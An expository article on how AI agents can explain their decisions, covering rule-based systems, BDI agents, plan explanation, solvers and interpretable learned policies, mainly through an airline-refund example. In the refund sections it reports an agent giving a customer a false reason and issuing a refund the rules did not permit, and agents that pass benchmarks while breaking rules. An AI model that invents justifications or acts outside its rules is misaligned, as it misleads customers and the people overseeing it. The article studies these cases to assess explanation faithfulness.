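# Tools for building AI agents that explain their decisions

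## What it means for an agent to explain a decision

An explainable agent is a computer program that acts toward a goal and can give people an account of why it acted as it did. Research on such agents is part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who build the systems, use them or live with the results. Much of the field developed around programs that make one prediction at a time, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a scan shows a tumour. An agent takes several steps, such as looking things up, exchanging messages and changing records, before it reaches the result that somebody wants explained. Many agents now run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to produce text, and nobody can tell how such an agent decides just by reading the numbers inside the network.

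Researchers have not settled what "explain" means here. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and reported that the field uses different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 publications and similarly reported that authors use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Saeed and Omlin propose that explainability provides insights to a particular audience to meet a particular need. This definition is loose, but it usefully implies that nobody can judge an explanation without knowing who asked for it and what they wanted to do with it.

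### A refund decision

An agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses actions and carries them out toward a goal. Its policy is its way of choosing an action in each situation. A policy can be ten lines of code or a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Companies also use "policy" for the instructions they write for their staff and software. Calling those instructions "rules" helps avoid confusing them with how the agent actually chooses, which may differ from what the company wrote.

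Suppose an airline puts an agent in charge of refund requests. The agent must grant a refund if any of these holds:

1. the passenger cancels within 24 hours of booking;
2. the airline cancelled the flight;
3. the passenger has insurance, and the insurance covers her reason for cancelling.

Otherwise it must refuse. Write $T$ for "within 24 hours", $C$ for "cancelled by the airline", $I$ for "insured" and $R$ for "reason covered". The rules then come to

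$$\text{grant} = T \lor C \lor (I \land R).$$

A passenger asks to cancel 30 hours after booking. The flight is operating. She has insurance, but her reason is a change of plans, and the insurance pays out only for health or weather. So $T$, $C$ and $R$ are false, $I$ is true, and the agent refuses.

The rules are a shortened version of those in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test in which agents serve simulated customers. The original cancellation policy has one more ground for cancelling, a business-class ticket. It also includes a warning that the booking software does not check the rules, so the agent has to apply them before it sends the command. If the agent misapplies them, the software will not stop it from cancelling a flight and triggering a refund.

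### From one prediction to a whole run

The refund decision could be a single prediction that takes four facts as input and outputs "refuse", but a real agent reaches it at the end of a run. The agent asks for the reservation number, calls a lookup tool, observes the booking time and the insurance, checks the flight's status, asks why the passenger wants to cancel, reads "change of plans", and refuses. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calls such a run a trajectory. Each step $t$ contributes a triple $(s_t, a_t, o_t)$: the agent's internal state (what it has noted so far and what it plans), the action it takes, which may be a tool call, and what it observes in return. The run ends in a final state with no action after it. A trace is the stored record of a trajectory, and the two can differ because a trace holds only what somebody arranged to store. For example,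 a log of messages and tool calls may contain every $a_t$ and $o_t$ but hardly anything of $s_t$.

Explaining a prediction means showing which inputs mattered and how, but explaining an agent's run also requires showing how the agent got those inputs. If the passenger has two bookings and the agent opens the wrong one, every later step might follow correctly from the wrong facts. An explanation of the final refusal (30 hours, flight operating, reason not covered) would then look correct, even though the mistake happened four steps earlier. For agents, Chaduvula and colleagues therefore recast the question as why the agent took this action now, given the other actions available and everything it had seen so far.

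They also tried to show the difference by experiment. For single predictions, they trained classifiers to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT, then used attribution to score how much each word contributed to a given output. The word rankings stayed fairly stable when they disturbed the data, with a rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) of 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network. For agents, they used 50 airline tasks from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of τ²-bench. A language model read the trace of each run without knowing whether the run had succeeded and flagged six kinds of violation, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the booking. It flagged lost state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. They then trained a small model to predict success from the six flags and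 applied attribution to it. This produced a sensible ranking of which violations tend to accompany failure overall, but did not diagnose any single run.

The percentages correspond to small counts, 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, and the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes for the same tasks. On a second benchmark, of web-browsing tasks, lost state did not separate failures from successes, but only two of the 33 runs succeeded, which left little chance of finding a difference. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers applied attribution only to a model of the flags, never to the agent's own choice of action at a given step. The conceptual point holds without the experiment: a score for each input to the last step cannot show that an earlier step supplied the wrong input.

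### The questions, and who asks them

Zhang and colleagues list six kinds of question that explanations answer: how, why, why not, what if, how to, and what else. For agents, "what next" also belongs on the list, because they keep acting after a decision. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a review of robots and other agents that interact with people face to face, calls for explanations of an agent's plans as well as its reasoning and its view of its surroundings. Four of the questions apply to the refused passenger as follows.

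| Question | Answer in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Why this? | No rule applies: 30 hours have passed, the flight is operating, and the insurance does not cover a change of plans. |
| Why not a refund under rule 3? | She has insurance, but it pays out only for health or weather. |
| What if? | A cancellation seven hours earlier, a flight cancelled by the airline, or an illness would each have led to a refund. Having no insurance would have changed nothing. |
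| What next? | The agent leaves the booking as it is. If the airline later cancels the flight, rule 2 applies. |

The "what if" row contains counterfactual explanations, which state what small change to the case would have changed the decision. All three are true, but they differ a good deal in what the passenger can do with them. She can't go back seven hours or make the airline cancel, and the remark about illness is useful to her mainly if she is willing to lie. So an explanation that helps someone check the agent's logic may be useless, or even harmful, as advice.

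An explanation depends on its audience. Saeed and Omlin distinguish subject experts, end users, and model builders. For agents that handle other people's affairs, four roles cover most cases.

A developer wants to know why the agent did the wrong thing so that she can fix it, and is willing to read a long trace. A user works with the agent and has to decide, often quickly, whether to go along with it. At the airline, this might be an employee who approves the agent's proposals. The affected person, here the passenger, needs to know whether the facts are right and whether to contest the result, and in some places the law gives her a claim to an explanation. An auditor cares less about one refusal than about whether the agent treats all such passengers according to the rules, and needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. A passenger who uses a chat window is both the user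 and the affected person, which is one reason the two roles get confused.

Not every decision needs an explanation. Saeed and Omlin mention two exceptions: decisions where errors have no serious consequences, and problems that people have studied and tested so thoroughly that they can trust the system anyway, such as sorting postal codes. Refund decisions arguably fit neither exception.

### Kinds of explanation, and ways to judge them

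An agent is readable by design if a person can read and follow the procedure that makes its decisions. For example, if a refund agent written as three if-statements refuses a passenger a refund, a person can explain the refusal by showing that each of the three conditions failed. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after an opaque system has decided. If a neural network had refused the passenger, a second program could feed it altered copies of her case. If the network granted the refund once her reason was changed to "illness", the program could report that the refusal depended on her reason.

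Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, as in "You were refused because your insurance does not cover a change of plans." A global explanation describes the agent's policy across all passengers, as in "The agent refunds late cancellations only when the airline cancelled or the insurance covers the reason." Either can come from a readable agent or from a post-hoc method.

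Now suppose that, because of a developer's mistake, the agent in service never checks insurance. It grants refunds under rules 1 and 2 and refuses everyone else, so it correctly refuses our passenger. The four yes-or-no facts can combine in sixteen ways, and the faulty agent's decision differs from the proper agent's in only one of them, when an insured passenger with a covered reason cancels late and the flight is operating. Suppose the faulty agent also has a text generator that tells our passenger her insurance does not cover a change of plans.

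Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to a person. This one is plausible because it cites a real rule and gets the passenger's circumstances right. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision. The explanation is still unfaithful, because the insurance played no part in the decision. (How to measure faithfulness when nobody can inspect the procedure is disputed.) A faithful explanation would have been "you cancelled after 24 hours and the flight is operating, and the agent checks nothing else". The passenger would have liked that less, but the airline would have learned that its agent was broken.

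Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the agent's decisions from its explanation or its policy. Someone who reads the polite message will expect the agent to grant a refund to a passenger who falls ill, but the faulty agent refuses her. The failed prediction shows that the explanation is wrong, even to an observer who has no access to the code, but only because someone tested the one combination of circumstances where the agent's decision differs from what the explanation implies.

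Real agents produce plausible explanations that turn out to be wrong. *MemComposer* (2026) reproduces a run similar to the refund case. A customer wants to cancel because of a change of plan and expects a full refund. The agent tells him he qualifies because he booked within the last 24 hours, asks him to confirm, and cancels the booking. The record shows a $104 charge and a $104 refund. According to a self-review attached to the run, the agent should have refused because the insurance does not cover a change of plan. If the review is right and the rules were like those above, the booking must have been more than 24 hours old, since the reason for cancelling would not have mattered before then. In that case, the agent gave the customer a specific reason that was false but would have justified the refund if true.

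### Five views of where the explanation should come from

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) lists six sources of explanation: the learning algorithm, analysis of the input features, a separate tool that models the whole system, a tool that explains one outcome, visualisation, and comparison with typical examples. All six concern machine-learning models. Agents that write prose and leave logs provide more sources, and developers now divide roughly into five camps.

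- The explanation should be the agent's own readable procedure, as in the expert systems of the 1970s. If people can follow the rules, goals or decision tree that the agent runs on, nobody has to reconstruct anything.
- A separate program should explain the agent from outside. Developers can then use whatever agent performs best and find out what drives it by varying its inputs and watching its decisions.
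- The explanation should come from the agent's internal activity. The computation inside the network is what produced the decision, so that is where its causes are.
- The agent should explain itself in words. A language model can write out its reasoning as it works, or answer questions afterwards, in a form that anyone can read.
- The explanation should rest on a record of what the agent did. Messages, tool calls and results are facts that others can inspect, whatever the agent claims about its motives.

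Chaduvula and colleagues propose combining these views by packaging the explanation with the evidence behind it and with signals of how much to trust it. Supporters of the different views disagree on three questions.

One test of an explanation is whether it is true to the decision. Readable procedures have the strongest case on this test and self-explanation has the weakest, since a model's written reasoning can be persuasive and still leave out what drove the choice. Another test is whether the explanation helps the person who gets it. Here the order may well reverse: a passenger can use two sentences of prose, but not a faithful map of a network's internal activity.

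The remaining question is whether the explanation lets anyone check that the decision followed the rules. A correct result doesn't show that it did. Yao and colleagues score an agent by comparing the final database with the one the rules require and checking its replies for the necessary information. They concede that a run can pass while breaking a rule, for example if the agent processes a return without the customer's explicit consent. *MemComposer* lists a run of this kind, in which the agent correctly left a reservation unchanged but kept offering the customer compensation that the rules did not justify.

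## Agents built from stated rules, goals and plans

The oldest way to make a program explain itself is to build it from statements that a person can read: rules, goals and facts about the task. The explanation and the decision then have the same source, which gives this view its strong claim to faithfulness. (Developers can also train a program to produce a readable policy from data, but the agents here run on knowledge that people wrote down.)

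### Rules that answer "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections using if-then rules that its builders collected from specialists. For example, if a staining test shows that an organism is gram-negative, and the organism is round, then it is probably *Neisseria*. Each conclusion has a certainty number, in this case 0.8.

The program works backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it finds the rules whose conclusions concern identity and checks whether their conditions hold, either by applying further rules or by asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program stores this work in a "history tree". Each node holds a goal, the rules the program tried for that goal, and the reason any of them failed.

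In the sample consultation, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program goes one step up the tree and prints rule 37: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the patient did *not* catch it in hospital, it probably belongs to a particular family of bacteria. The doctor types WHY again and gets rule 3, which uses the family to determine the organism's identity. HOW goes down the tree instead. When the doctor asks how the program established the point about oxygen, it cites rule 27. When she asks about the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

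The program answers "why not" questions in a similar way, by looking up the rules that would have led to the missing conclusion and reporting what blocked them. For the refused airline passenger, it would list the three failed conditions.

Generating explanations from rules depends on the rules having a regular form. MYCIN's builders composed its rules from a library of 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so changing a rule automatically changes its explanation. Programmers who instead store a ready-made sentence beside each piece of code can change one and forget to update the other.

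### What a rule leaves out

A rule trace shows which rule the program applied, but not why the rule is a good one. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, made this objection after working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a small gap between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. Asked how it dealt with calcium, the program translated its own code: if the blood calcium level is above 10, set the reduction factor to 0.75 and add the condition to a list of reasons. This describes the code accurately but omits the medical reason for the rule. High calcium and digitalis each make parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its rhythm, and the two together can be fatal.

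The programmers knew this when they wrote the rule, but they left it out because the program gives correct doses without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. A translation of the code can answer their questions about the program's methods, but not their questions about reasons ("Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?") or about what the program's own questions meant.

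*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* also argues that MYCIN's rules are compressed models of disease, and that only the underlying models can justify them.

In XPLAIN, Swartout's remedy, a second program writes the adviser and keeps a record of how it did so. People supply this program with a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contains facts about causes, for example that low potassium makes the heart more prone to irregular rhythms. The domain principles are general methods. One of them is, roughly, that if a finding adds to a drug's dangerous effect, the adviser should check for that finding and lower the dose if it is present.

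XPLAIN starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, including "anticipate toxicity". For this goal it selects the principle above and searches the domain model for findings that fit. It gets two matches, high calcium and low potassium, and writes a check for each. It repeats the process until only basic operations remain, and stores every step. When a doctor later asks why the adviser wants her patient's potassium level, XPLAIN traces the stored steps back to the causes and explains that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart's rhythm less stable, so the adviser lowers the dose. If she then asks about calcium, she gets a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

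This is an improvement, since a doctor can disagree with a causal claim in a way that she can't disagree with "set the factor to 0.75". But XPLAIN's justifications still stop at some point. It can show why the dose goes down, but the developer has to supply any numerical weights the method needs. Swartout also left the questions about meaning unanswered. Developers had more work too, because they now had to put into the system the knowledge that the original programmers had kept in their heads.

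### Goals and beliefs

Unlike MYCIN, which gives advice, an agent acts, and people usually explain actions by what someone wanted and believed. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents store data in these same categories. A belief is a stored statement about the world, a desire is a state that the agent's program aims for, and an intention is a course of action that it has committed to. Developers typically arrange the goals in a tree. The top goal splits into subgoals, subgoals split into actions, and conditions on the branches determine when each is available. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) notes that such an agent usually keeps a log of its past beliefs, goals and actions, so an explanation can draw on what the agent had stored at the time.

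*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for deriving an explanation from the tree. In the paper's example, an agent has to get coffee and has three options. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card to get it. The coffee in Ann's office is better, but Ann, a colleague, has to be in. Shop coffee is good but expensive. Ann is out, so the office isn't an option. The agent takes its own card, although a colleague's card is also available, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone then asks why it took its own card.

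The algorithm starts at that action and climbs.

1. It collects the goals above the action, here getting kitchen coffee. It skips goals that merely offer a choice, because "to get coffee" is less informative than "to get kitchen coffee".
2. It collects the conditions that made the action possible: a staff card was available, and the agent had its own.
3. At each choice along the way, it looks at the options the agent didn't take. If an option was unavailable, the reason goes in as a belief (Ann was out). If it was available, a preference goes in: own card over a colleague's, kitchen over shop.

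That makes six factors, which is a long answer to a simple question. But people who ask "why did you do that?" often mean "why did you do that instead of this?", and the answer to this contrastive question can be shorter because it omits whatever the two options share. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation is just that the agent had its own card and preferred it. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, Winikoff found that the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than ten factors.

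The preference is the weak part of this answer. In the basic version, the algorithm infers that the agent preferred its own card from the fact that the other card was available and the agent didn't take it. This makes the explanation nearly circular, because it explains the choice by a preference inferred from that same choice. Winikoff points out that developers can add how each option affects what the agent values, which would give a proper reason, but they then have to specify those effects as well.

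### What users made of such explanations

*Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, reports three small studies of which parts of the tree people want to hear about. In each, software characters acted out a task and people judged explanations of the characters' actions.

Eight navy instructors who were experts in shipboard firefighting first wrote their own explanations. Of these 88 explanations, 62 had one element and 26 had two, and the researchers could classify every element as a belief or a goal. Twenty people who knew nothing about firefighting then chose among ready-made explanations of a lead firefighter's actions. They chose beliefs 97% of the time for actions that depended on a condition and 85% of the time for actions that depended on picking one of several options. Thirty people who could make pancakes rated explanations of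 a cook's actions, and on average they scored goals higher than beliefs.

Newcomers may need the facts of the situation, while people who know the task want to know what the action was for. The numbers are too small to settle this, and the tasks also differed. No type of explanation averaged above 3.4 out of 5 for usefulness in the pancake study, possibly because each contained only one element. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues concluded from the same study, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, that every action seemed to need at least one element besides its immediate goal. The resulting guideline is to give the goal and the belief directly above the action. All of these results are opinions about usefulness, and the researchers left testing whether trainees learn more to future work.

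Harbers and colleagues also point out that two trees can produce the same behaviour but different explanations. If a developer inserts a subgoal "go to the shop" above "cycle to the shop", the agent behaves as before, but the explanation becomes "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop". This matters for faithfulness because even an explanation taken directly from the agent's own structure depends on decisions that the developer may have made for convenience.

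Winikoff tested his explanations on 104 people, who read about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone and got a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with a median of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. When he showed people both kinds, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

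Surprisingly, full explanations did no better than no explanation, and in two of the six scenarios, people who got a full explanation were significantly less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations are risky too, because they depend on guessing which alternative the person has in mind. One compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may be what people wanted to know. The trust figures don't measure understanding, though.

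Both systems in the study acted sensibly, so more trust was the right response. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped people notice a bad action. Winikoff also excluded 27 people whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which could have affected the results.

### Why this plan and not another

Some agents work out a whole plan before acting. They use a model of the task that lists the possible actions, the conditions each requires, its effects and the resources it uses. They then search for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the fewest resources. Users of these agents naturally want to know why the agent chose one plan rather than another.

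*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the user's suggested alternative as an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner can then look for the best plan that satisfies it. Suppose the airline's agent rebooks a passenger through Amsterdam, and the employee who approves its proposals asks why not Paris. The planner solves the problem again with Paris as a requirement and finds a trip that costs €370, compared with €270 through Amsterdam. The price comparison doesn't explain why she expected Paris to be cheaper.

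Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from her expectation. If a plan is the best one in the agent's model and looks wrong to a person, the person must have a different model of the task. An explanation should then change her model until the plan looks best there too. Write $M$ for the agent's model, $H$ for the person's model as the agent represents it, and $\pi^*$ for the plan. The task is to find a set of changes $E$, taken from the differences between $M$ and $H$, that solves

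$$\min_E |E| \quad \text{such that } \pi^* \text{ is optimal in } H + E.$$

In the rebooking case, the employee knows that the fare is €200 through Paris and €230 through Amsterdam. The agent's model also includes a €50 bag fee and a required €120 hotel night for the Paris trip, and a €40 change fee for the Amsterdam trip.

| What the employee knows besides the fares | Paris | Amsterdam | Cheaper |
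|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €200 | €230 | Paris |
| Bag fee | €250 | €230 | Amsterdam |
| Hotel | €320 | €230 | Amsterdam |
| Change fee | €200 | €270 | Paris |
| Bag fee and change fee | €250 | €270 | Paris |
| Hotel and change fee | €320 | €270 | Amsterdam |
| All three | €370 | €270 | Amsterdam |

Without extra facts, the plan looks wrong to her. Learning about either the bag fee or the hotel is enough to fix that, so there are two smallest explanations, each with one change. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that smallest explanations are not always unique, and that users value equivalent ones differently.

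If the agent mentions only the bag fee and the employee later hears about the change fee, Paris looks cheaper again, and she may reasonably feel misled. The hotel explanation would still hold whatever else she learned from the agent's model. Researchers call such an explanation monotonic. When no single fact is enough for a monotonic explanation, adding another one or two seems worthwhile.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the agent must estimate what the person already knows, and a wrong estimate produces an explanation that repeats facts she knows or omits ones she needs. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up, adds that even with such an estimate, it is hard to allow for people's preferences and limited attention. Second, the method changes only the person's model, not the agent's. If the hotel price in the agent's model is out of date, the explanation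 passes the mistake on to the employee. She can catch it only because the explanation states the price, which is still better than a bare assurance that Amsterdam is cheapest.

### Proofs and arguments for a refusal

A logic program states rules so that a general-purpose reasoner can derive conclusions from them. The refund rules become three lines, with ":-" meaning "if" and a comma meaning "and":

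```
grant :- within_24_hours.
grant :- cancelled_by_airline.
grant :- insured, reason_covered.
```

The reasoner can justify a refund by showing one line whose conditions hold, but to justify a refusal it has to show that every line fails. The three conditions our passenger doesn't meet are enough to guarantee the refusal, so the smallest sufficient reason doesn't include her insurance.

Many logic programs treat a statement as false if they can't derive it. If the passenger was ill and nobody recorded it, `reason_covered` fails just as it would if she had changed her mind. A good justification should therefore distinguish "your reason is not covered" from "we have no record of a covered reason", because the passenger can do something about a missing record.

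Argumentation makes objections part of the agent's reasoning. The program represents a case as arguments that attack one another, and accepts an argument if every attack on it fails. For example, a passenger might argue that she is due a refund because she has insurance, and the airline might counter that the policy excludes changes of plan. If nothing attacks the counterargument, the agent accepts it and refuses the refund. If the passenger then adds that her plans changed because she broke her leg, this defeats the counterargument and restores the case for a refund, unless the airline has a further objection, such as a missing medical certificate. The explanation shows which argument decided the outcome, so the passenger can see what she would have to answer to change it.

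Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues surveyed explanation methods across logic, argumentation and planning in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020). They found that most methods answer "why" or "why not" questions, and that few yet explain how a person could get a different result.

### The price of readable reasoning

The obvious objection is the work of writing all this down, and Swartout's experience suggests that good explanations need more knowledge than good decisions do. Some of the work can be reused. He reports that most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would apply to any drug, so a new application would mainly need new facts. But the three refund rules are easy to write only because they leave "reason covered" undefined. A complete version would have to specify whether a sick child or a doctor's advice not to fly counts as a covered reason.

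An agent built from stated rules can be brittle. If volcanic ash closes a passenger's destination airport while her flight is still officially operating, the refund rules give an answer only if someone has decided whether ash counts as weather. An advantage of readable rules is that a person can see when none covers the case. Swartout considers this one of the main uses of explanation, because it can show that a program is working outside its expertise. It only helps if someone looks, however, and an agent that handles refunds by itself may process many such cases before anyone does.

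People may also be unable to follow reasoning that is readable in principle. Čyras and colleagues argue that using symbols is hardly enough to make modern reasoning systems explainable. A planner's proof that no cheaper trip exists may have to rule out thousands of individually simple combinations. All the remedies above leave things out, whether they use contrasts, find the smallest sets of changes or give only the nearest goal and belief. I think this weakens the claim to faithfulness less than it might seem, because the omitted steps remain available to anyone who asks.

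### A language model in front of a solver

Language models have changed the economics of this approach. A solver is a program that takes formal statements and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. It can't read an email. A language model can, so developers now use one to translate a request into formal terms and leave the decision to the solver. (Other systems let the language model decide and use formal rules only to check its output.)

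*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for travel planning. A language model turns a request's dates, budget and preferences into constraints written as code, and a solver searches for a trip that meets them. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States, the system produced a valid plan for 93.9% of requests. OpenAI's o1-preview did so for 10% without a solver, but it dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of how current models would do alone.

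When no plan exists, the solver can also help explain why by returning a set of constraints that conflict, such as a low budget and a demand for expensive hotels. The language model uses this set to suggest what the traveller might change. On two collections of impossible requests, the system reached a workable modified request in 81.6% and 91.7% of cases on average.

If the solver is sound, its conclusions follow from the statements it receives, so any mistake must come from those statements or from a step after the solver has finished. For example, a passenger might write, "My mother is in hospital and I need to stay with her," and the language model has to set `reason_covered` to true or false. If the insurance covers only the traveller's own health and the model wrongly sets the value to true, the solver will still produce a valid proof that the passenger should get a refund. The proof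 explains how the decision follows from the facts the solver was given, but not why the model read the message as it did, which remains the opaque part of the agent.

The company's rules also need translating, but an employee can review that translation once and reuse it, whereas each new message could be misread. A lookup tool can supply the wrong booking. If a language model turns the proof back into prose, it can add a reason the solver never used. Developers can prevent this with fixed templates like MYCIN's. They also have to make sure the agent can issue a refund only when the solver's result permits it, since otherwise the proof may describe a decision the agent didn't follow.

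As a partial safeguard against the misreading, suggested by MYCIN's "You said so", the agent can list the facts it extracted beside the words they came from before it acts. The list might read "Reason for cancelling: illness of a relative. Covered: yes." The passenger can correct the first entry and an employee who knows the insurance terms can correct the second, without either of them reading the proof.

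## Learned agents whose policy can be read

Learning a policy from data avoids much of the work of writing rules by hand, but it usually produces an opaque neural network. Some researchers argue that this opacity is avoidable, because a program can also learn a policy in a readable form, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations of opaque models for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Her main objection is that a second model built to explain an opaque one can't be completely faithful to it, since a perfect match would be a readable replacement for the original. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who gets an explanation can't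 tell whether hers is.

A simple model can closely match another model's outputs and still give the wrong explanation for them. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of the scores that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can predict the scores well without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

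Her alternative is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

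Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar error rates on the Florida data. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. The list isn't obviously fair, but a young man who objects to its first rule can see the rule and argue about it.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{wrong predictions}}{\text{all cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

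If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took under a minute on the Florida data, but problems of this kind are very hard to compute in general. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a company would struggle to make money from four lines that anyone can copy. She proposes that regulators forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable methods are.

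The proposal depends on how often a readable model performs as well as an unreadable one. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a "myth", at least for data whose inputs already have a clear meaning. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

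Her examples are single predictions, though, whereas an agent that makes one mistake at the wrong moment can ruin a whole run.

### A decision tree that imitates a network

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, such as the position and speed of a ball, takes an action, and receives a number called a reward. The goal of training is a policy that earns as much total reward as possible. $V(s)$ is the reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows its policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The policy is usually a neural network.

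Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turn such a network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The obvious way to do this is to record the network playing and train a tree to copy its moves. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these lead it into states that the network never visited, for which the recording has no examples. Their method, VIPER, instead works in rounds:

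1. The latest tree plays, and the program records the states it reaches. (In the first round the network plays.)
2. The program looks up what the network would have done in each of those states.
3. It adds these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a training set from the whole collection, favouring states where a wrong action is costly, and trains a new tree on it.

At the end it keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The weight that decides how often a state appears in the training set is

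$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the difference between following the network's policy and taking the worst available action. Suppose the agent is playing Pong and can expect a reward of 10. While the ball is at the far end, even the worst move leaves it with 9, so the weight is 1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move leaves it with 0, so the weight is 10 and the state appears ten times as often. A small tree can ask only a few questions, and the weighting makes it use them where they matter.

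Choosing between policies by counting their mistakes can select the worse one. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which a policy that always goes left matches the best policy in nearly every state but earns nothing, because it misses the one turn that leads to the reward. A policy that always goes right is wrong in nearly every state but earns almost the maximum reward.

They report these results:

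| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (keep a pole upright on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (a wall replaces the opponent) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (make a simulated robot run) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the maximum possible. In Atari Pong, the tree worked from a few numbers describing the ball and paddle, while the network worked from images. A tree trained without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting together.

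If developers use such a tree to choose the agent's moves, an explanation that quotes its questions and answers is faithful, because they are the decision procedure. If the network still chooses the moves and the tree is only used to explain them, Rudin's objection applies in full.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

They wanted to prove things about the policy and made it readable partly for that reason. For toy Pong, they wrote the tree and the game's physics as one set of formal statements and had a solver look for a starting position from which the paddle misses the ball. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss.

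Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand and found two possible repairs. They could add a question at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that region, or make the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses from the starting positions checked. The original network didn't fail in this case, but they point out that they cannot tell whether it fails in others.

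The other proofs are narrower. One shows that the pole in cart-pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a simplified version of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove that the system settles around its goal, but found that neither the tree nor the network had this property, despite perfect scores. They had to train a new tree, with a classical control method as the teacher, and proved the property for a small region around the goal.

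The researchers had no equations for Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that the tree wins. Instead, they measured how much a state can change before the tree changes its move. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A tool for checking neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. The measurement shows that the policy is steady at those points, but not that its moves are good.

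### Policies written as programs

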